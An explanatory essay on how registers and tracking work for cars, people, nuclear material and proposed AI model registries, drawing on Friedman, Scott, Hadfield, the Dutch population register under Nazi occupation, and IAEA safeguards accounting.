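# Registering and tracking people, hazardous technologies and highly capable AI

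## What registration and tracking are for

A register is an official list of people, organisations or things that a public body keeps under legal rules. Most people are registered within weeks of being born, and later encounter registers of voters, companies, land, doctors and cars. A light aircraft has a mark painted on it that identifies its register entry, which names the owner. Regulators also keep records of sealed radioactive sources, the small metal capsules inside some hospital machines and industrial gauges. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes an American register of products containing nuclear material that lists each product's design, who may possess it and the limits on its use.

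Until recently, an AI model, the trained system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, had no such entry in most countries. China was an early exception, with registers for algorithms and chatbots. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that in the United States, a developer had to register its company like any other business, and the maker of a medical device had to register the device even if it contained AI, but the model itself was not on any list.

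Governments may have been slow to catch up with an important technology, or registers may be poorly suited to AI models. The older systems for registering and tracking people and hazardous technologies are the best evidence available on that point, but people often use one name for the several different jobs these systems do.

### One car, four kinds of control

British cars show how registration differs from identification, permission and safety standards. According to *What's the story with black and silver number plates?* (2015), a note from DVLA, the country's vehicle agency, the first number, A1, followed the Motor Car Act 1903, and every vehicle since has had to be registered and display its number. The number is an identifier that points to one entry in the register, and registration is the duty to have that entry. Registration alone grants no permission and sets no safety standard,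 so a car with bald tyres can have a valid number.

The MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test, checks for bald tyres. Once a car's MOT has run out, nobody may drive or park it on the road, except on the way to a repair or a booked test. The maximum fine is £1,000, according to the government's guidance, *Getting an MOT*. This is licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority has approved it.

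Tracking means following where a registered thing is, or who holds it, over time. A toll camera, for example, reads a car's plate and logs the time and place, and enough cameras together can reconstruct a journey. Many registers involve no tracking. A vehicle agency can hold a complete and accurate entry for a car without knowing where the car has been.

Now suppose the car's driver knocks down a cyclist and drives off, breaking the legal duty to stop and report the accident. A witness remembers the plate, and the police use it to find the registered keeper, who may not have been driving. The register doesn't show who was, so the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires the person keeping the car to tell the police, normally within 28 days of a written notice. Failing to do so is an offence, but a keeper who did not know who was driving, and could not with reasonable diligence have found out, has a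 defence. A company must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that keeping none was reasonable, which gives any firm with a fleet a good reason to keep a log.

Traceability means working back like this from an event or object to the person or organisation responsible. In this case it required a readable plate, an accurate register entry and a legal duty to answer questions, but it didn't require a camera to follow the car.

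People overlook the distinction between registration and licensing more often than the others. The economist Milton Friedman (1962) drew it clearly in *Capitalism and Freedom*. Under registration, people who engage in some activity must put their names on an official list, and officials may not refuse anyone willing to be listed. Under licensing, people must show competence or pass some test before they can engage in the activity. Friedman placed certification between the two. Under certification, the state vouches for some practitioners but lets the rest work too.

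Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, and that some "registration" schemes work more like licensing. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency reviews a pesticide's safety before registering it. Registration means much less for medical devices. Factories that make devices for the American market must generally register every year with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and list their products, but the agency warns shoppers that the resulting entry "does not denote approval, clearance, or authorization". Some sellers still display official-looking registration certificates. The FDA does not issue these certificates and has asked the firms that produce them to stop.

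Friedman expected registration to lead to licensing anyway. People in a trade care far more about its rules than their customers do, so they press for registration to become certification and then licensing, which they can use to keep competitors out. His evidence comes from occupations, especially American medicine. Cars have no guild to press for stricter rules, so it is less obvious that a register of things would develop in the same way.

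### Legibility

The best-known account of why states register and track people and technologies comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He describes the premodern state as "partially blind". Its officials knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land, whereabouts or even identity, so their interventions were often crude and self-defeating. Scott calls what they lacked legibility. A society is legible when an official who has never been there can understand it from a list or a map, and a state can tax, protect or regulate only what its officials can see in this way.

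*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Scott, 2010), an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound, gives the example of a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. Locals manage, but an ambulance dispatcher who hears that somebody is bleeding to death on the Durham Road doesn't know where to send the ambulance. The name on the state's maps, Route 77, removes that ambiguity.

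Permanent surnames help officials identify people, as the route number helps them identify the road. Most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. When Florence tried in 1427 to record its inhabitants' names, ages, homes, land and wealth, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Surnames were less common where there were fewer officials. The survey failed, largely because Tuscans had little doubt about its purpose and were slow to cooperate.

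Scott also stresses what officials lose by simplifying, and how people respond. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a clever proxy for size because an assessor could count them from outside. Peasants then built and altered their homes to have as few openings as possible, and according to Scott their health suffered for generations.

The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), argued against having the state see as little as possible. He wrote that a state that cannot see a society cannot protect it from bandits and local bosses, but that a state that can see it offers no protection against the state's own "fits of ideological terror". The ambulance on Route 77 is a fair example of the first point, and the later misuse of some population registers supports the second.

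Hadfield uses Scott's idea to explain the history of registers. Early authorities mapped plots of land and recorded who owed tax on them. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE, European states did the same well over a thousand years later, and colonial powers later imposed them abroad. Officials recorded births, marriages, deaths and land transfers for tax purposes. Medieval rulers granted guilds, and later trading companies, the exclusive right to a trade, and these bodies kept lists of their own members and owners. Registration of cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings came much later.

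Over that period, the reasons for keeping a register shift from collecting revenue to sharing out privileges, and then to making someone answer for harm. The guild rolls are the original example of what Friedman complained about, because they existed to decide who could enter a trade and who would share the proceeds. Hadfield, who sketches this history, advocates registers for AI and draws mostly on registers that became established. The history should also include Florence's tax register of 1427.

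### Four uses

The simplest use of a register is to see what exists. An agency that knows which factories make which devices can connect a series of injury reports to a product, and a government with a list of chemicals in circulation has a starting point for its response when one turns out to be toxic.

Another purpose is to find who is responsible. McKernon and colleagues give the example of company registration, which requires a business to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf. A customer with a grievance can then sue without hunting down the shareholders. Friedman, who disliked most occupational controls, accepted a simpler version for taxi drivers. If every driver has a number displayed in the cab, a passenger who has been robbed at night need only remember the number to identify the driver.

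Registers also help officials enforce rules by listing who must follow them. A sales tax, for example, is hard to collect without a list of shops. Organizations outside government can do some of the checking. Employers face penalties if they don't check that a recruit may legally work, and so do banks if they don't check that a business customer is properly registered. Hadfield would put a similar duty on companies that buy AI services.

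The last use is withdrawing permission. A doctor or lawyer who breaks the profession's rules can lose their registration and with it the right to practise. Hadfield hopes registration can work the same way for AI. If buyers must keep checking that a model is registered, suspending its registration would act as an "off-switch" that quickly halts its deployment.

This use fits badly with the definition of registration, since a bare list gives no permission to revoke. Revocation needs two further rules, one that forbids working, selling or buying without an entry, and one that lets an official remove an entry. A register with both rules is something like a licence that everyone receives on request and can lose for cause. This may be sensible, but it is also a step along the path Friedman described. A supporter of AI registration who offers both a light reporting duty and an off-switch is offering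 two rather different things.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model, as the term is used here, is a large neural network, which is a very long series of arithmetical steps that turns an input, such as a typed question converted into numbers, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. A learning procedure, rather than a programmer, finds these steps by trial and error on a large amount of data, and even the developers cannot fully explain the result. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though each law defines the term differently.

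A trained model's weights are the numbers it learned, stored in a computer file. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Many companies keep the file on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish the file for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, and these are called open-weight models. The difference matters a great deal for an off-switch, because a developer can cut off access to its own servers but cannot recall a file that strangers have copied.

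Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A capability threshold is a line set by what an AI system can do, or by a proxy such as training compute. Training compute is a rough proxy. Guha and colleagues point to research in which better methods drew from smaller models abilities that only the largest had shown before. Software tools or further training can also raise a model's abilities after release.

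An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to make contracts with suppliers and perhaps hire people. An unpaid supplier would want to know whom to sue, and the name of the underlying model would not be enough, since one model can power many agents working for different people.

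Hadfield argues that AI models in particular need a register because governments know mostly what developers choose to tell them. A regulator can buy a car or a pacemaker, take it apart and test it, but the data and methods behind the most advanced models stay inside private companies. In 2023 she and two co-authors therefore proposed a national register of the largest models. This is a good argument for making developers disclose information, but it leaves open whether a register can keep track of something as easy to copy as a file.

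### Five questions to ask of any register

Registers differ in the unit they record. Britain registers each vehicle, and DVLA's *Vehicle registration numbers and number plates* (2022) explains that the number stays with the car through a sale unless the keeper applies to move it. The FDA records both the factory and the device. An AI register might record developers, families of models, single versions or every copy of the weights, and the work involved would differ enormously.

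A register needs a threshold for what it includes. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, applies to substances that a firm makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. A threshold that is too low can bring in more registrations than the regulator can handle. Guha and colleagues mention that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held more than 120,000 of them when they were writing. A threshold that measures the wrong quantity encourages people to avoid the rule by changing that quantity, as the French did when they had fewer windows in their houses to reduce their tax.

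Registration needs a way to match a thing to its record. British number plates have used a standard typeface since 2001 to make them easier to read, and suppliers must see proof of the customer's identity and right to use the number. Criminals get round this by cloning, which means copying the number of a car of the same make, model and colour as the one they have stolen. The register entry for that number is still correct, so fines for the stolen car go to the keeper of the other car.

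Registers differ in who may read them. People who lobby for foreign governments in the United States must file copies of the material they distribute, which the public can inspect. Hadfield would keep developers' disclosures about their models confidential to the government, as tax returns are. This protects trade secrets but stops outsiders from spotting false entries. When the entries are about people, the worry is more about the officials who read them. Friedman thought even plain registration was a first step towards requiring everyone to carry an identity card.

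Penalties for failing to register or report can be severe, but they do not always have much effect. A foreign agent who wilfully fails to register risks up to five years in prison. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, and fines for delay can reach thousands of dollars a day. Yet Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55% broke the reporting rules. Officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone, so many of the required results arrived late or not at all.

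## Registering people

Civil registration is the official recording of births, marriages and deaths. In England, a midwife or hospital must notify the health service of a birth within 36 hours, and the baby gets a number for its medical records. The parents then have 42 days to see a registrar, who enters the child's name, the date and place of birth and the parents' details in the register. The birth certificate is an official copy of that entry, so a passport office that doubts a certificate can check it against the register.

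Many countries also give each newborn a personal number, such as Estonia's personal code, which other agencies use to link their records on the same person. A tax office and a hospital that both hold the number can tell apart two people with the same name and combine their records on either one.

Some countries go further and keep a population register. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how states have misused population data, describes this as a continuous record of every member of the population, including their current address. The Netherlands has had such registers since 1850. According to *Overbrenging Amsterdamse woningkaarten 1954-1989*, by the archive inspector Richard van den Belt, a royal decree required every municipality to keep the results of the latest census up to date.

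A population register tracks people, though slowly, as they move from one address to the next. A birth register records people without tracking them, because the entry for a birth stays the same wherever the child goes to live.

### A right that many children still lack

Article 7 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, requires states to register every child immediately after birth. It also gives the child the right to a name and to acquire a nationality. Registration comes first because the other rights are hard to claim without it. Official proof of age helps protect a girl whose family wants to marry her off at fourteen, or a boy whom an army wants to recruit. A record of where and to whom a child was born is often the best evidence of nationality.

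Target 16.9 of the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members agreed in 2015, is to provide legal identity for all, including birth registration, by 2030. According to UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024), 77% of children under five have had their births registered, up from 75% in 2019. About 150 million have not, with especially large gaps in sub-Saharan Africa. At two percentage points every five years, registration will not be universal by 2030 or for a long time afterwards.

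The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people, adults as well as children, have no official proof of identity. The total was about 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Many of the 800 million are children whose births were never registered, so this figure overlaps with UNICEF's.

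### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Once most people have an official identity, governments are tempted to make them prove it more often. India's Aadhaar system gives residents a twelve-digit number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, some dealers at the local ration shops that sell subsidised grain to poor households had been recording false sales and selling the grain elsewhere. The state decided to require customers to scan a fingerprint in the shop, which would be checked against Aadhaar before the dealer could record a sale.

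Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested this in an experiment covering about 15 million recipients. The state introduced the fingerprint readers in some areas before others, in random order. The fingerprint check alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing, and it slightly raised the average recipient's cost of collecting the ration. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10% less than similar households in areas without the check.

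Then the state began using the new sales records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If the records implied that a dealer still had grain in stock, the state sent less the next month. Much less grain went missing, but households also received less, because dealers who had already sold the missing grain now had too little to hand out. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

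Researchers disagree about how far the reforms worked. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors complained that public summaries of the study implied there was experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced theft, when there was none. They are right on this point, because the randomised part of the study tested the fingerprint check, and theft fell only after the change in grain deliveries, which the state did not assign at random. The evidence that some households lost food is stronger, since for the unlinked households it comes from the experiment.

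The trouble in Jharkhand came from requiring people to match a record in the register before they could receive food. An incomplete register does little harm to the people missing from it until someone denies them a service because they aren't listed.

### Registers for the police and registers for everyone

American sex-offender registers offer a rare chance to measure how a register's effects depend on who can read it. States adopted two kinds of law, mostly in the 1990s. Registration laws require people convicted of sex offences to give the police their address and other details, which the police keep confidential. Notification laws make those details public, on paper, on a website or through letters to neighbours.

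*Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (Prescott and Rockoff, 2011) used monthly crime reports from police agencies in 15 states that had introduced these laws at different times. It also estimated how many people were on each register, which made it possible to separate the laws' effect on registered people from their effect on everyone else. A law with an empty register can only deter people who are not yet on it, while any effect on people already listed should grow as the list does. Michigan's register was empty when it opened, whereas Massachusetts applied its law to old convictions and started with nearly 8,000 names.

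Police-only registers seemed to reduce sex offences. Each additional registered offender per 10,000 residents was associated with about 1% fewer reported sex offences. For a register of average size, the estimated total effect was a fall of about 13%, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The clearest fall was in offences against neighbours and acquaintances. Offences by strangers did not rise, so offenders do not seem to have looked further away for victims.

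Laws that made the register public coincided with a fall of about 13% in reported offences, apparently because people with no record feared being exposed. But the benefit shrank as the register grew, and for a register of average size, adding public access made no detectable difference. Prescott and Rockoff tentatively suggest that exposure makes it so hard for listed people to find work, housing and friends that they have less to lose by offending again. Their data cover only reported crimes and don't identify which offenders were already listed. They did not find the same patterns in car theft, fraud and several other crimes, which makes it less likely that they had picked up a general trend in crime.

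Later work is less encouraging about both kinds of law. Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, pooled 18 studies covering 474,640 people released from prison and found no significant effect on reoffending. Perhaps neither kind of law has any effect. The result could also arise if police registers reduced reoffending and public ones increased it, because Prescott and Rockoff's estimates of these two effects on listed offenders roughly cancel out. The case for keeping such a register confidential is therefore reasonable but not settled.

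### The Netherlands under occupation

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the director-general of the Dutch statistical office, reported good progress on a new population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social researchers. The register included each person's religion. Seltzer and Anderson note that it was complete before the German invasion of May 1940.

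The occupiers defined Jews by their grandparents, so they needed more information than the existing entries contained. According to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who governed the country, ordered in January 1941 that everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent register by 24 February. As far as historians know, hardly anyone refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jews.

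Local officials copied the answers onto cards in the population register and sent the forms to the national inspectorate of registers in The Hague. Its head, J. L. Lentz, was a respected specialist who quickly adapted the general system to make separate registers of Jews and Gypsies. His staff, with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, produced two copies of a card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that chose whom to deport. The work took months because 80,000 of those registered lived in Amsterdam. The German security police did not want to wait, so they told municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists. In 1942 they demanded the lists again.

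Trains to the death camps began leaving in mid-July 1942. From September, about half of the Jews in Amsterdam who received an order to report for transport did not turn up, although they knew the punishment could be death. The Germans then had to fetch them from their homes, and the register held their addresses.

People in hiding usually relied on false identity cards. An official could detect a forged card by comparing it with the population register, so a group that made forgeries decided to destroy the Amsterdam register. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* describes how nine members of the group arrived on the evening of 27 March 1943, dressed as police officers, and overpowered the guards. They emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured a flammable liquid over the papers and set explosives, starting a fire that was visible from far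 away.

The sculptor Gerrit van der Veen and the painter Willem Arondéus had led the planning and had taken care that nobody would die. The fire destroyed only part of the records. The Germans caught most of the group and, as TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* reports, shot twelve men, including Arondéus, in the dunes near Overveen.

In a second attack, on 11 April 1944, six British Mosquito bombers struck the Kleykamp building in The Hague, which held national population records. The Dutch underground had urged the raid. According to the Anne Frank House, 59 employees died. Unknown to the people who asked for the raid, some of them had been secretly altering documents to sabotage identity checks. The loss of the files made it much easier to forge identity cards and look after people in hiding, but by then most of the Dutch Jews who would die in the war were already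 dead.

### How much did the register matter?

About 104,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, or 74%, died in the Holocaust. In Belgium the figure was about 38% of 66,000, and in France about 25% of 320,000. These numbers come from Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands*, an essay on why the three countries' death rates differed so much. Other historians' figures vary by a percentage point or two.

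The register may explain part of the difference. In a 1989 comparison of the three countries, the historian Hans Blom gave great weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete register and hard-to-forge identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson also think the register played an important part. They note that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registering.

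Griffioen and Zeller explain the gap without mentioning the register. In their account, the German police in the Netherlands controlled the deportations almost alone, which let them use deception. They issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then cancelled them group by group. In Belgium the police relied on violent raids from the start, and the remaining Jews rushed into hiding. Networks that could hide people also formed later in the Netherlands than in Belgium, after the strikes of April and May 1943.

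Croes instead looked within the Netherlands. He and Peter Tammes took surviving copies of the lists that municipalities had made for the Germans, which covered 126,619 people in 306 places, and matched them by computer against a memorial book of the dead. They counted anyone without a match as a survivor, so spelling mistakes raised the calculated survival rate to 29.6%, slightly above the true figure of about 27%.

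Only 20% of the Jews in the province of Drenthe survived, compared with 56% in Zeeland. Among the larger cities, 24% survived in Rotterdam and 46% in Utrecht. Yet officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere. Croes concludes that registration alone did not doom anyone and could at most make persecution easier. He says it cannot explain the low national survival rate, and suspects that the ferocity of the hunt for people in hiding mattered more.

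That last step does not follow, because a factor that was the same in Drenthe and Zeeland could have lowered survival in both, even though it can't explain why they differ. Testing this would require comparing places with good and bad registers under similar persecution, which nobody has been able to do. The Belgian figures slightly favour Croes's view. Only 35% of the Jews in Antwerp survived, against 63% in Brussels, so a city could come close to Dutch death rates without the Dutch register.

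Croes's data also weaken the argument about refugees. Across the country, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, though they did better in Amsterdam, where many of them held posts on the Jewish Council. Jews of other foreign nationalities did survive more often, but everyone in his data was on a registration list, so avoiding registration cannot be the reason.

Even the effect of the hunt for Jews in hiding is uncertain. Croes estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of some 28,000 in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number hid. Griffioen and Zeller think the share caught in the Netherlands was closer to a third, because the 12,000 probably include people arrested for breaking the curfew or not wearing the star. The hunt's effect is also hard to separate from the register's, because checking identity cards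 against the register was one way to find people hiding under false names.

The register most likely made the killing faster and hiding more dangerous, but nobody has measured by how much. It was not enough on its own, as the survivors in Zeeland and Utrecht show. Methorst had built it for town halls and researchers, but the German police had it within three years of his report.

### Other misuses

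The Dutch register is one of ten cases in which Seltzer and Anderson found that officials had used population data in major human rights abuses, or had tried to build systems that made such use more likely. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust.

In the 1930s, the Belgian colonial administration in Rwanda registered people as Hutu or Tutsi, fixing categories that had been rather fluid. The register and its identity cards remained in use after colonial rule ended. Until the genocide began in April 1994, local offices were still sending the capital monthly figures and lists classified by ethnicity, and the killers used this information to plan the killings. How much it helped them is less clear than in the Dutch case.

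Officials can use population data to find members of a group without knowing their names. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their removal and internment. The block counts were detailed enough for soldiers to work out where to go, while statewide counts would have been of little practical use to them.

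In the 1880s, the authorities at the San Carlos reservation in Arizona gave each man a numbered brass tag whose shape showed his tribe, and punished anyone who failed to wear it. A memoir from 1901 describes how an officer settled a case of deer poaching by walking down a line of men, reading their tags and picking out the ones he wanted. He traced the men by their tags in the same way that police trace a car by its plate.

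Seltzer and Anderson also asked why the officials involved had cooperated. In the twentieth-century cases, ideology and fear seemed to matter less than professional zeal and the chance to expand a department. Their example is Lentz, a capable technician who wanted a better register and was given the opportunity to build one by the occupation.

### Safeguards

The most reliable protection is to leave dangerous facts out of the records. Soon after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. In 1946 they told municipalities to send in the cards marked with a "J" to be destroyed. Croes could do his study only because many town halls had kept copies of the lists they made for the Germans. A French law of 1978 restricted the storage of computer records on people's racial origins, religion, political opinions and union membership.

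This has a drawback. In Britain and the United States, some of the strongest supporters of collecting data on ethnicity are advocates for minorities, who need the figures to show discrimination. It is also hard to predict which facts will become dangerous, because persecutors have sometimes targeted city dwellers or educated people.

Purpose limits allow officials to hold a fact but restrict what they may do with it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Data on religion and ethnic origin get extra protection. The purpose rule is meant to prevent the kind of change of use that took place in the Netherlands, but it works only if the government obeys the law. American census law promised confidentiality, but Congress set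 that promise aside in both world wars. Even before Congress acted in the second, the director of the Census Bureau had signalled that he was willing to ignore the promise.

Other safeguards make misuse slower or more expensive. When Seltzer and Anderson were writing, the Netherlands deliberately kept its population register decentralised so that there was no single national file to seize. One survey on a sensitive subject kept people's names and answers in separate files, and stored the file linking them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. Such measures partly address the concern that a register gives a government too much power, which critics also raise about registers of AI models.

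Access logs let people see who has read their records. Since 2017, Estonians have been able to check which state agencies have looked at their data. The log is voluntary for agencies and covers 22 databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, said the log had already exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that, if parliament passes it, would extend the log to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the security service.

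A log of this kind works well for catching an official who looks up a neighbour. It offers much weaker protection against the state itself, which runs the log and decides what appears in it. Under the Estonian bill, people the authorities put under surveillance would find out only after the proceedings had ended.

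## Accounting for nuclear material and radioactive sources

Much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas, so record keepers can't count it one item at a time, as a population register can count people. They have to measure it, and every measurement has some error.

Uranium and plutonium are the most important materials for nuclear weapons. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Plutonium forms inside running reactors, and a reprocessing plant can extract it by dissolving the used fuel.

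Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Safeguards are checks meant to reveal quickly whether a government has diverted material from civilian use to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out. Its inspectors can report a diversion but have no power to stop it, and other governments decide how to respond.

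### From declaration to inspection

A state begins by telling the IAEA what nuclear material and facilities it has. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, lists the government's duties, which are to send accounting reports on its nuclear material and design information on its facilities, and to let inspectors in to verify both. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. This is registration in the strict sense, because the IAEA doesn't license plants and cannot refuse to list them.

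Inspectors use the design information to see where material enters and leaves a plant, and so to decide where to measure it and where to put cameras. States once had to supply this information only about 180 days before a new plant received nuclear material. The current rule requires it as soon as a government decides to build the plant.

The plant's operator does most of the measuring. Staff weigh containers, analyse samples of the contents and record every transfer in or out. They typically stop work once a year to clean out the equipment and measure all the material on the site. The government passes the results to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the plant's records and measure a random selection of the material again.

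Inspectors can account for some nuclear material by counting items. A finished fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that goes into a reactor, carries a serial number that they can check against a list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the nuclear system as a model for tracking AI chips, which can also be counted.

Measuring everything again at each visit would take far too long, so once inspectors have checked a container, they close it with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it, and cameras record the room. If the seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If somebody breaks the seal or the camera loses power, they have to measure again.

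These accounts and inspections cover only the sites a government has declared, so even perfect inspections would miss a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that states may adopt. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, the protocol covers everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, allows visits to suspect sites at short notice, and gives inspectors more authority to look for undeclared work.

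### The significant quantity

The IAEA calls the amount of missing nuclear material it aims to detect a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that somebody could make one bomb, allowing for material lost while making it. *Unsafeguardable*, a critical study of safeguards at fuel plants, gives the official figures as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

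The 8 kg figure for plutonium is the loss that the whole system should be able to detect. A government must declare much smaller amounts, so the figure is a different kind of threshold from the one-tonne limit in European chemicals law.

Critics think the IAEA's figures for the amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that are all lower than the IAEA's, even for a builder with little technical skill. Lowering the official figures would make the detection problem even harder.

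The system also has deadlines, set out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor. It allows three months if the material is still in spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive and needs chemical treatment before the material can be used in a weapon. For low-enriched or natural uranium, which would need much more enrichment, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 and the deadline is a year. The deadlines can be longer for states that have adopted the additional protocol and satisfied the IAEA that they have no undeclared material.

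### The balance equation

Accountants at a nuclear plant compare what should be there with what they find. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,200 kg and ships 7,150 kg. It should have 550 kg left, but the staff measure 542 kg. The missing 8 kg is one significant quantity. A weapons programme may have it, or it may never have existed because instruments read slightly high when the material arrived.

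If the uncertainty in the plant's measurements is 1% of the plutonium it handles, one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around the true value, is 72 kg. A plant from which nothing had been taken would show a larger discrepancy than that, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. A shortfall of 8 kg is therefore almost no evidence that plutonium has been taken.

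The inspectors must choose how big a shortfall should trigger an alarm. If they will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of years, they must set the alarm level at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 119 kg. But a real loss of 119 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the measured shortfall as to increase it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be twice the alarm level, or 238 kg. This is about 3.3 standard deviations, or about 30 significant quantities.

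A thief who took only 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. On these figures, the yearly balance would be close to useless for detecting a loss of that size.

These round numbers are close to those in a published analysis. In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same calculation for the large reprocessing plant that Japan planned at Rokkasho. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who revisited the work fifteen years later, reports that Miller also assumed a 1% error and multiplied it by 3.29. Miller got 246 kg because the throughput was slightly larger. The IAEA once used the same formula to set a relaxed target for each plant, based on what its instruments could achieve. It later dropped these targets. Lyman suggests this could have been meant to hide how poor the results were, though he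 acknowledges that others saw it as a move to stricter standards.

### More frequent balances

A plant can reduce the error in its plutonium accounts, measured in kilograms, by closing them more often. If it closes them every week, it has handled much less plutonium since the last time, so a 1% error amounts to much less.

| Accounts closed | Plutonium handled in between | One standard deviation | Smallest loss reliably detected |
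|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7,200 kg | 72 kg | 238 kg |
| Monthly | 600 kg | 6 kg | about 20 kg |
| Weekly | 138 kg | 1.4 kg | about 4.6 kg |

Miller likewise found that weekly accounts could detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But the table overstates how well the method works, because it ignores the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the pipes and tanks. A proper inventory, including the cleaning, takes about a week, so no plant could do one every week and still run. Staff have to estimate how much plutonium is in the equipment while the plant is running, and the method's accuracy depends on those estimates.

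Slow theft is harder to catch. Somebody who removed about 150 grams a week would have 8 kg after a year, and no single week's figures would look odd. Statistical tests can look for a small shortfall that keeps recurring. But if a scale reads slightly high every week, its errors add up rather than cancel, and the result looks much like slow theft.

The other reply is containment and surveillance. A reprocessing plant has thick walls and few exits, so inspectors can watch the exits with cameras and radiation detectors. Anyone diverting plutonium then has to get past these as well as the accounts. This is a good reply to the claim that someone could remove 238 kg unnoticed, but it concedes that the accounts alone might not show a loss. If a camera fails, inspectors also face an awkward choice, because measuring everything again may not settle whether any plutonium is missing.

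### Tokai and THORP

Japan's older plants at Tokai show how long an innocent discrepancy can last. At a fuel factory there, plutonium powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

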